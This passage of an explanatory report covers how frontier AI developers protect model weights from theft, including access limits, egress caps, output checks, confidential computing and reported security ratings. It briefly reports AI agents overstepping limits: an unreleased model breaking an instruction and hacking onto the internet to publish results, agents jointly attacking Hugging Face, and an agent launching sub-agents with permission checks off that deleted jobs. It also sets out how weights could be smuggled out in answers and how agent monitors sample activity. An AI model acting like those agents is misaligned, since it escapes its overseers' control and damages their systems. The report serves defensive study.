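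The quota therefore protects well against one dishonest researcher, but not against an intruder who controls most of the accounts. RAND also suggests a much stricter limit, which would keep all researchers' combined output below 1 per cent of the model's size per year. For the same model, that would be ten gigabytes a year, or 200 megabytes for each of the 50 researchers. This limit would make many kinds of research impractical.

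### Logs, suppliers and staff

A log of who used the weights is useful only if an intruder can't erase it and somebody reads it. From SL2 upwards, the developer stores the log in a system where nobody can edit old entries. At SL3, software checks for unusual behaviour, such as a jump in outgoing data, and staff read a sample of the records. The developer may also set traps called honeypots, such as a fake weights file that sits on a badly protected server and triggers an alarm when anyone opens it. Anthropic uses honeypots, although many of the experts RAND consulted thought them ineffective.

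A supplier's staff or software may have a route into the developer's systems, so SL3 requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer. SL3 also requires the developer to keep an inventory of all its software and install critical updates on staff devices within two days, compared with two weeks at SL1. Faster updates give attackers less time to exploit a published flaw, but the SolarWinds attack showed that developers still need to check their suppliers.

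SL3 also calls for enforcing rules in software wherever possible, because people make mistakes. RAND gives the example of millions of emails meant for the US military, whose addresses end in .mil, that senders misaddressed to Mali's .ml domain.

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. At SL3 the developer runs background checks on all employees, with more thorough checks every six months on those who have access to the weights. It also trains staff to report suspicious approaches and behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports giving staff an easy way to report concerns, but the figure covers only thieves who were caught and doesn't measure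 how many innocent employees behaved similarly.

Outside teams then attack the system to test whether the controls work together. SL1 requires only a yearly review by the developer's own staff, and SL2 adds a test by an accredited outside company. At SL3, an elite, well-funded team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can act as a dishonest insider as well as an intruder. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence. The team tests each layer as if the other had already failed, and the system fails the test if either layer fails.

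### The same task at SL3

With these controls, the researcher can still debug the model but never holds a copy of it. The table shows her steps through the limited server.

| Step | What happens at SL3 | Whom it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | She uses an approved, fully updated work device and a physical security key | A criminal with a stolen password or an exploit for a known flaw |
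| Asking for access | She explains why she needs it, security staff review the request, and the permission expires | An employee with no reason to use the weights, or an intruder with an old account |
| Running the test | She uploads her debugging code to the server that holds the weights | An intruder on her laptop looking for a copy |
| Receiving results | The server returns data up to her quota | An insider trying to copy the model in pieces |
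| Changing the server's software | Another person has to approve any change she proposes | A dishonest engineer, or a thief using an engineer's login |
| Afterwards | Software checks her activity over many sessions, and staff may read the record | A patient thief who takes a little at a time |

She has to plan her requests because of the quota. One average for each of 100 layers takes up less than a kilobyte. But if she requests every number that one layer calculates for a 10,000-token document, and the layer produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, the result would be 320 megabytes. Three layers would use nearly her whole monthly quota.

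She would also have to adapt her tools, because many are built to load the full weights. If she couldn't, she could use the isolated network, which RAND considers promising for work that needs the most flexibility. But it costs more and is harder to provide for many people.

### RAND's 2026 control set

RAND turned SL3 into a standardised set of 262 controls in August 2026. It adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue groups its controls into families such as access control, audit, personnel security and supply chain risk management. Many security engineers and auditors already know it, which should make the new set easier to adopt and check.

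The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's 2024 list had 38, but probably only strong states could use eight of them. That leaves 30, so the two lists may largely overlap on the attacks SL3 has to stop.

RAND designed the set of controls for developers to introduce in stages over six to twelve months. Developers have to centralise the weights early because many other controls depend on it. RAND's 2024 list of urgent measures also put centralisation first, followed by reducing the number of authorised people and hardening the interfaces. The same list included outside testing, several layers of defence, insider-threat programmes and confidential computing, which protects weights while a machine is using them. None of these measures was in wide use in 2024, though RAND thought developers could introduce all of them within a year.

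The new timetable is an estimate, and a developer that has neglected the lower levels may need longer. Anthropic's quick progress on security in 2026 makes the timetable more plausible, although Anthropic set its own targets, which may have been easier than RAND's.

### What developers report, and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, which are part of a set of more than 100. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Work devices run only approved programs (allowlisting). Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to important code so that others can confirm who made them. Anthropic also introduced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that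 hold the weights.

Business partners that run Anthropic's models must use equivalent controls, including their own protections against insiders. This requirement matters because Meta's and Mistral's weights leaked through outsiders who had legitimate copies.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers less than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders, meaning employees who have no access to systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it temporarily, counts as a "sophisticated" insider, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard would stop them. The researcher in the example would be a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 excludes her, whereas RAND's SL3 includes insiders with real access. Two-person approval would still make theft harder for her, but Anthropic did not claim that it was enough.

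Anthropic also disclosed that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce. About 5.2 per cent of its staff worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company, whichever is larger. Anthropic might have fallen slightly short of this if RAND's definition excludes the adjacent roles.

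Outsiders have examined some of these controls. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It also reports that outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. A certification is good evidence that a company has an organised security programme, but weak evidence that a criminal group couldn't steal its weights. The design review is more relevant, but readers have only Anthropic's summary of it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was still insufficient against sophisticated insiders.

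OpenAI has described its controls in more general terms. In 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's policy of giving third parties access to its most capable models through an API, so that the weights "remain controlled". In 2026, while working on GPT-6 Astra, the company announced stronger encryption and isolation. In December it told reporters that it used multiple layers of protection, some based on AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from these statements how many employees can reach the weights, or whether any of them can copy the full file.

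Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL2 for future models, but this doesn't establish which controls it already uses. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already follow the practices at its lower security levels. Neither confirms what a particular company does, and the reported outside ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI, at or just below SL3, come from unnamed sources.

### How few people should have access?

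RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 sets a different limit for each kind of access. It allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the server with limited output, up to 50 to use the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

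Giving fewer employees access to the weights lowers the chance that one of them helps a thief. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that someone bribes, threatens or tricks a given employee into helping. The chance that at least one helps in a given year is then about 39 per cent with 100 authorised employees and about 10 per cent with 20. A developer can also screen a small group more thoroughly and notice more easily when one of its members behaves strangely.

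But spies choose their targets deliberately, and the most useful recruit may be among the 20 people who keep their access. Limiting access to a very small group may also delay everyone else's work. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that better security at the two companies would require restricting employees' access to sensitive information. Free Press Journal adds that such measures could slow the development of new models.

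Much of the disagreement depends on what access allows a person to do. A hundred researchers who can each take out one gigabyte a month are less dangerous than 20 who can each copy the whole file. RAND therefore argues that narrower interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. The case for letting only a few people copy the full weights is strong, because developers rarely need to copy them and can plan for it. If the interface prevents researchers from extracting the model, the case for limiting debugging to a few people is weaker, because many researchers need to debug often.

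Anthropic's account of its two-person approval system doesn't give the number of employees who may request access. Publishing that number for each kind of access would help outsiders judge the system and would reveal little to an attacker about how to defeat it.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do much of the work inside these companies. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. An agent needs permissions to write or run code, and some of these may let it reach the weights.

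A dishonest employee could use an AI agent to steal a model's weights. Transformer points out that staff often test versions of models without the usual safeguards, and these versions would be less likely to refuse. An agent may also exceed its instructions without anyone trying to steal anything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This is weak evidence that the model could have stolen its own weights, which are far larger than test results, but much better evidence that developers can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent from releasing data.

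Expiring permissions, narrow interfaces and logs can restrict agents as well as people, but background checks and the threat of prosecution work only on people. The number of authorised people also becomes less informative, because each of them may run many agents. If 100 researchers each gave their permissions to ten agents, 1,000 agents could reach the weights while the developer still met a limit of 100 people. Output quotas work better, as long as all of a researcher's agents share her quota.

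A second approval is worth less if another agent gives it. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake or fall for the same trick. They may even cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, where a mistake would do less damage. RAND's rule that two people must approve every change is safer for the software that guards the weights.

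Chaver estimates that few people work on these problems. Agents could help with some of the monitoring, for example by reading every entry in an access log when staff have time only for a sample. The developer would have to give such an agent read-only access to the log and no access to the weights.

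## How can weights be kept from leaving a data centre?

A frontier model's weights take up several terabytes, while its written answers to customers are usually only a few kilobytes long. Developers can therefore make theft harder by capping how much data leaves the servers and checking what it contains. They can also run the model on hardware that hides the weights from an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. Disconnecting the servers altogether would be safer, but RAND points out that customers need online access to these models, which limits how far a commercial developer can isolate them.

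### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues modelled a theft from a server that answers customers. The attacker already controls the server and can read the weights, but can't walk out with a disk. Because the company inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts they control. The number of days this takes, T, is

T = (size of the weights × fraction left after compression) / (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of the output that carries stolen data)

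If the company has the same chance p of noticing the attack each day, a theft that takes T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues' formula works only if the compression term means the fraction of the original size that remains, such as 1/16, though they call it a ratio.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the thief controls 10,000 accounts. Each account receives 30 kilobytes of text a day, or about ten pages, and a tenth of that can carry stolen data. The thief then gets 30 megabytes a day.

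| Compression | Time needed | Chance of success if daily detection is 0.1% | Chance of success if daily detection is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 66,700 days (183 years) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 16-fold | About 4,200 days (11 years) | 1.5% | Practically zero |
| 100-fold | About 670 days (22 months) | 51% | 0.1% |

Compressing the weights turns a theft that would almost certainly fail into one that succeeds about half the time, unless the company gets better at detecting it. When the daily chance of detection, p, is small, the thief's chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T, the number of days the theft takes. Making detection ten times more likely each day therefore helps as much as making the theft take ten times longer.

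In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish thefts by speed. If many servers each leak a small part of the model at once, the theft may be over before anyone can respond. If the leak takes days or weeks, security staff have time to stop it. If it takes years, the stolen model may be outdated by the end, but it could still do harm.

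Brown and colleagues consider a much larger attack than the one in the example. They assume that the model takes up 3.6 terabytes and has 100 million daily users, and that the thief could control up to 0.2 per cent of them, or 200,000 accounts, without arousing suspicion. Their formula then gives the following times.

| What each account receives in a day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
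| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A single image a day speeds up the theft about 51-fold, more than the compression does. A company that adds speech or video to its service therefore makes theft much easier unless it also changes how data leaves its servers. The video case is hypothetical, since Brown and colleagues imagine a future in which people talk to animated characters for half an hour a day.

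The model leaves out some things that would make theft harder. Compressing the weights takes computing power on the server the thief has broken into, and someone might notice that. A thief who uses more accounts to finish sooner may also attract more attention, but the formula keeps the daily chance of detection the same. On the other hand, the 0.1 per cent figure is only an assumption, and a very careful thief might do better. The results are most useful for comparing defences and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

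### How far weights can shrink

The evidence for 16-fold compression is much better than the evidence for 100-fold. The model with 1.5 billion weights lost little quality at about one bit per weight, but it did much worse when Brown and colleagues cut it to 0.58 bits per weight, about 28 times smaller than the original. Its score on the general knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 48.4 per cent, where guessing would earn about 25 per cent.

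A model with 7 billion weights did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 per cent at three bits per weight, and to 48.5 per cent at about one and a half. After compression, Brown and colleagues retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one. The shorter retraining could explain the drop, so the two results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

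Brown and colleagues base their case for more than 100-fold compression on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. But they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. Their 32-fold figure is also slightly higher than the strongest compression in their main experiments.

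All these ratios are relative to 16 bits per weight, but many developers already store their models more compactly. Kimi K3 uses about four and a half bits per weight, so compressing it to one bit per weight would make the file less than five times smaller. The size of the final file matters more than the ratio, and a trillion weights at one bit each take up 125 gigabytes whichever version the thief started from.

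### Limiting what leaves

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. Without one, a thief with a fast connection wouldn't need to hide the weights in answers to customers. At ten gigabits per second, copying out 2 terabytes would take less than half an hour. Brown and colleagues' model assumes that the company limits its traffic to what customers need, so a developer without such a limit could lose its weights much sooner than they estimate.

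They consider upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defences. They credit the idea to Greenblatt, who in 2024 also proposed compressing the model's answers before they leave, so that the company could set a lower limit.

But a limit on total traffic isn't enough to protect a very popular service. If 100 million people each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, the company sends out 3 terabytes, nearly the size of the model in Brown and colleagues' calculation, and the limit has to allow all of it. Much of the protection then comes from limits on individual accounts and servers, and from how hard it is for an attacker to control enough accounts. Research clusters and storage systems need to send out far less data, so a company can set much stricter limits there.

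Some researchers put more emphasis than others on how much a limit on outgoing data can achieve without too much disruption. Rinberg and colleagues look for a way to check the data instead of only reducing it, because providers have to let large amounts in and out, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Demand also varies, so a limit set for an average hour would cut customers off at busy times, while one set for the busiest hour would leave spare capacity that a thief could use at night. Strict quotas inside the company also slow research.

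Anthropic's description of its early egress limits doesn't include a rate, so outsiders can't use the formula to estimate how long a theft would take. They also can't tell how much the limits have slowed Anthropic's own staff.

Brown and colleagues suggest another way to handle images, speech and video. The server with the language model could send only text to separate machines, which would turn it into speech or pictures. The language model's link could then stay narrow, even if the service as a whole sent out large files. This works only when the valuable model produces text, because a server whose model generates video directly needs a fast connection.

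### Checking answers against a rerun

A company can also check whether the model wrote the answers that left its servers. Simple filters can flag strings of numbers or text to which a language model assigns low probability, but these catch only clumsy attempts to smuggle out weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose a stricter check based on how language models choose words.

At each step, a model calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the program then picks one partly at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the program should pick the same tokens again. The check has three stages:

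1. A gateway outside the model's server records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and runs the same model on them.
3. Software compares the tokens that the model should have picked with the ones that went out, and reports suspicious differences to the security team.

Even when nobody has tampered with the output, a rerun doesn't always match it exactly, because chips may round numbers differently depending on what else they are processing. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens were uncertain for this reason. A thief can hide data only where the checker would accept more than one token. A choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit, whereas a free choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could carry almost 16.

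They tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check cut the information a thief could send out in answers by more than 99.5 per cent, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

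This comparison assumes a thief who can use all of the output. The thief in the earlier example used only a tenth, so a cap of 0.5 per cent would slow that theft roughly 20-fold. With 100-fold compression, the theft would take about 13,000 days instead of 670, and the thief would almost certainly be detected if the chance of detection were 0.1 per cent a day. The check could therefore undo most of the thief's gain from compression.

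The check takes less computation than generating the answers again, because the checking server already has the whole answer and can process every token at once. Chips do this about three to five times more efficiently than they write new text. The company also doesn't need to check every message. A terabyte a day is about 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1 per cent of them carried stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of these.

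False alarms could be a larger problem, and the paper reports their rate inconsistently, as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. A security team could combine the results for each account or server before investigating, but it would have to decide in advance how a thief is likely to spread the data across them.

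The method also works only if the intruder can't control the checking server or the records and can't predict which answers the company will check. An intruder who has taken over the main servers may be able to reach the checking server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server largely disconnected, or running a copy of the software from before the break-in. They leave open how many uncertain tokens a thief could produce with carefully chosen prompts, and their main tests don't cover speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models.

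The check detects hidden data but doesn't stop it from leaving unless the company holds back each answer until the answer passes. That would make customers wait longer, so a company might instead slow down the accounts or chips that produce the most suspicious tokens. The same comparison can reveal bugs in the software that runs the model, so developers have a reason to use the check even if they consider this kind of theft unlikely.

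### Marking the weights

A watermark can help after a theft by showing where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in a model by making small changes to one layer. The message is long enough to record the time and the data centre or server. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. After training the model further on 1.2 million tokens, they could still recover the message without errors.

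This test is less demanding than a real theft. The thief in their compression experiment retrained the model on a billion tokens, roughly 800 times as many as this test used. Compression could also damage the mark, because it changes weights throughout the model. Brown and colleagues did not test the mark against someone deliberately trying to remove it, either.

A developer has to see the stolen weights to read a watermark, so watermarks are useful for leaks like those of LLaMA and the Mistral model, which appeared on the public internet. If every partner had received a copy with a different mark, the developer might have been able to identify the source. If a state ran a stolen model in its own data centre, the developer would have nothing to examine.

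Brown and colleagues tried two ways of changing the weights to make them harder to steal, with less encouraging results. In one, they trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder. That makes little difference to a thief who can shrink the file 16-fold.

They also examined a proposal to keep changing the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. But they found a mathematical way to undo much of the change, and recovered a useful layer with little computing power. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder, so changing the weights may still slow a thief down, but it doesn't give the lasting protection it seems to offer.

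### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while a model is running, when encrypted storage no longer helps. It does the work inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. Gekker and colleagues describe its main components, which typically work together as follows:

1. **Encrypted delivery.** The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the data centre without the key.
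2. **Proof from the hardware.** The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected environment and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. This proof is called attestation.
3. **Release of the key.** The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are right, it sends the key to that environment only.
4. **Protected use.** The software decrypts the weights and runs the model, while the hardware stops other programs from reading its memory. Answers leave in encrypted form.

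A cloud company's administrator can normally read almost anything on a server. With this arrangement, the administrator can start or stop the machine but should not be able to read the weights, and neither should an intruder who steals the administrator's login. This lets developers run closed models on computers they rent from other companies.

The proof only shows which software is running, though. An intruder may be able to exploit a flaw in the approved software to take control of it inside the protected environment. The intruder could then hide data in the model's answers, so a developer still needs egress limits and output checks. Researchers may also need tools to study a model's internal workings, and the developer has to trust each tool it approves.

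*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that current graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, control access to their main memory but don't encrypt its contents. Someone with physical access to a GPU might therefore recover the weights by probing its memory directly. Encrypting the memory would slow every calculation, because the GPU reads the weights again for each token. Side channels, such as timing or power use, also remain a risk.

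The protection has to cover every machine that handles the weights. A frontier model may run on dozens of chips, and Jain and colleagues point out that one unprotected machine is enough to expose the part of the model it holds. The largest protected group they identify is a single rack of Nvidia hardware, the Vera Rubin NVL72. That protection does not cover connections between racks. They also report that protected models take roughly 10 to 20 per cent longer to respond, which may discourage companies that compete on speed.

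The developer also has to trust the chip maker, which usually manages the keys behind the proof. A thief with those keys could make an unprotected computer look like a protected one and receive the weights. A government could try to compel the chip maker to help, or secretly weaken the product, as American and German intelligence did with Crypto AG's cipher machines. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a dishonest cloud administrator, but much less well against a state that can influence the supply of chips.

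### Scrambling the GPU's memory

CloakLM is meant to make the unencrypted memory less useful to a thief. The programs that run language models usually place the weights in large, continuous blocks and load the layers in order, so someone who copies the raw memory can use this regular layout to reassemble the model. CloakLM changes the order of the layers and scatters the pieces across memory. It also sends dummy traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer, which slows down a thief who uses the same connection.

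Jain and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the memory ranges they measured were continuous in the standard layout, compared with under 3 per cent with CloakLM. They could rebuild an 11-gigabyte part of a model from a standard memory copy in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

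The defence adds very little delay. Loading takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and scattering the pieces takes about a second and a half per GPU. Jain and colleagues tested models with 8 to 30 billion weights and measured no delay in their answers once they were running. Some developers might therefore use the defence on machines where confidential computing is unavailable or too slow.

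Shuffling the order of the weights offers much weaker protection than encryption, because the numbers themselves remain readable. A thief who has copied them can spend months working out the order, not just eight hours, and may find a better method than the one tested. Eight minutes is also too short for most security teams to respond unless an automatic system cuts the connection.

CloakLM assumes that the intruder doesn't control the computer running the model, since the operating system can reveal where each piece is. This excludes the attacker in Brown and colleagues' calculation, who already has access to the readable weights. Jain and colleagues also had to simulate one of their two attacks because it requires special hardware to listen to the connection between the processor and the GPU. They tested it on a small classifier that sorts inputs into two categories, so it provides little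 evidence about a large language model. Their results support no more than their stated aim of making theft more expensive.

### A sealed device for weights

Gekker and colleagues want researchers to develop a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. It would take in text and return answers, but it would have no command for copying the weights. It would also have no operating system for an intruder to take over. If someone tried to open it, it would erase its contents.

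Companies already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. Keys are tiny and the calculations with them are simple, but a secure weight module, the equivalent device for model weights, would need to hold a large model and run almost as fast as an ordinary AI chip. The suggested slowdown is less than 10 per cent. Gekker and colleagues propose a chip that can perform only the operations a language model needs. It would keep the weights in a separate area of memory, with fixed connections that don't let the weights out.

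A simpler device should be easier to check. An ordinary protected server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them might expose the weights. If the device performs only a small, fixed set of operations, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a test in which a team of attackers failed to find a way in.

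Several design problems remain. Engineers need a secure way to update the device, because updates can introduce flaws as well as fix them. Specialist firms estimate that it would take between 18 months and four years to develop resistance to physical tampering by a state. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete device to be several years away.

Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues consider this problem unsolved for many uses. They suggest restricting what the module reveals, for example by hiding the model's reasoning or adding small random changes to its output, but each restriction makes the service less useful to honest customers.

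### What developers can use now

| Defence | State of development |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | In use at Anthropic since 2025, in an early form |
| Checking answers against a rerun | Tested on open models; Rinberg and colleagues also thank someone who implemented it in practice, but don't say where |
| Watermarks that trace a theft | Tested on one layer of a model |
| Confidential computing | Chips and cloud services are on sale, but most models run without it |
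| Scrambled GPU memory | A research prototype that works with common software |
| Secure weight module | A proposal |

Confidential computing is the most developed hardware defence, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among all their priorities for AI security. OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring it to the systems that serve customers. But Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. Companies still have to manage keys for many machines and find ways to investigate incidents without looking inside the protected environment. Chip makers also lack a common format for proving what their hardware is running.

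Most of this work concerns models that customers already use. Gekker and colleagues list protected training as future work, so a model may have weaker hardware protection in the months before its release than afterwards.

Customer demand may speed up the adoption of confidential computing, at least for finished models. The hardware that hides weights from a cloud company can also hide a bank's or hospital's data from the AI developer, and some customers already require this. Developers can therefore sell it as a feature, which gives them a commercial reason to pay for it even if they think theft is unlikely.

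## How secure are the leading developers now, and what would stop a state?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminal groups away from their weights, but neither appears able to stop a determined attack by a leading state. The evidence for Anthropic is largely the company's own assessment, while the evidence for OpenAI comes more from a newspaper report.

### The reported ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level for withstanding criminal syndicates and insiders. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and Daily Sabah adds that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Other outlets' accounts of the report don't say who made the assessments, or whether they tried to break in or only reviewed documents.

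Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, agrees with the rating. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). She considers SL3 well below what a company needs to defend against a state such as China. Her view adds some support for the rating, but she may be drawing on the same assessments as the unnamed sources.

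Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema relays. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and mentioned its multiple layers of protection. That reply is compatible with the rating, since RAND already expects two layers at SL3.

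Earlier estimates fell in a similar range. Jeffrey Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on the highest security level. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. Both estimates were informal. Defences may have improved even though the ratings stayed similar, because a company has to keep improving to hold the same rating as AI strengthens its attackers.

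### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is better evidence than the press report, because the company had little to gain from admitting weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes its appendix on weight security. Anthropic aims its protections at criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several zero-days in one attack, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop them. Anthropic can't see inside its rivals' systems, so its claim about them is weaker evidence than its claim about itself.

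Anthropic's exclusions make a rating just below SL3 plausible even if the unnamed sources are unreliable, because RAND's SL3 covers insiders with real access. OpenAI has published much less about which attackers its controls should stop, so outsiders can't check its rating in the same way.

The appendix lists ten controls. Some, such as two-person approval and egress limits, were in Anthropic's 2025 description. Others include hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and rules that reject sensitive commands from unapproved network locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them and doesn't say which six controls they apply to. Withholding these details is a sensible precaution against attackers, but it means readers can't tell whether the caveats are minor exceptions or serious gaps.

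Anthropic also publishes how much of its AI agents' activity it monitors, which matters because agents can act as insiders. According to rud.is, one monitor covers a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor samples exchanges independently at the lower rate, there is an 82 per cent chance that it would sample none of 100 exchanges by an agent (0.998¹⁰⁰). These monitors are meant to detect misbehaving models and don't replace the logs of who has opened the weights.

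In one incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of these agents because of the deletion. An agent that had copied files without damaging anything might have gone unnoticed.

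Another incident is more reassuring about the security of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring missed the access for weeks, but the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The barrier between the contractors' platform and the weights held, so the contractors took no weights, and they did not breach the core networks.

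Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the company's report but did not.

Anthropic expects securing model weights to become harder because it is adding data centres from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and because models are improving faster than defences. It also expects its own safeguards to make theft more attractive. If a company checks its customers carefully and prevents distillation, someone who wants a model without safeguards has fewer alternatives to stealing it.

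### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The reported assessments cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Thiergart said that most people look to Google as a leader in security, but she also cited the case of Linwei Ding, the engineer who took Google's trade secrets. That theft didn't involve weights and took place years ago, so it is weak evidence about Google's security today.

Even less is public about Meta and xAI. Thiergart said in 2025 that some frontier developers still seemed to be at a much lower level of security than the rest, but she didn't say which, so her remark isn't a rating of any particular company.

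Chinese developers that publish their weights, such as Moonshot AI, need to protect a model mainly before its release, from theft and from anyone planting a backdoor that would spread to every user.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND's benchmarks for the top two levels assume that the attacker will get past some of the defences. SL3 already limits who can reach the weights and what they can take out. The higher levels go further in several ways:

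- **Isolated storage.** The developer separates the systems that hold the weights from its ordinary network, so that taking over an employee's account or laptop doesn't provide a route to them.
- **Critical checks in hardware.** An intruder who controls a server can rewrite a software limit on outgoing data. To get around a limit built into a physical device, the intruder would have to replace or tamper with the device.
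- **Trusted suppliers.** A state may alter a chip, a program or an update before the developer receives it, so the developer has to know who made each important component and check it.
- **More layers of defence.** RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

If an attacker had an independent 50 per cent chance of defeating each layer of security, it would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent of the time and eight layers 0.4 per cent of the time. In practice, one weakness may defeat several layers at once. If the attacker had a 5 per cent chance of recruiting an administrator who controlled all eight, the overall risk would be slightly more than 5 per cent, and adding a ninth layer under the same administrator would hardly reduce it. The layers therefore need different suppliers, staff and software if each is to add much protection.

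RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 without developing new technology, and that developers would probably need the government's help. Thiergart similarly thinks SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires companies and government to build a solution together.

### The SL5 Standard

The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to specify the highest level. It lists 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to the NIST catalogue that RAND also used for SL3. A technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, contributed to it. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, although the document states that this doesn't imply they endorse all of it.

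The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to operate at that level today. The draft therefore starts with the measures that take years to prepare. A company can't quickly add radio shielding to a finished building, redesign a chip or build up a vetted workforce.

| Area | What the draft asks for | Main difficulty |
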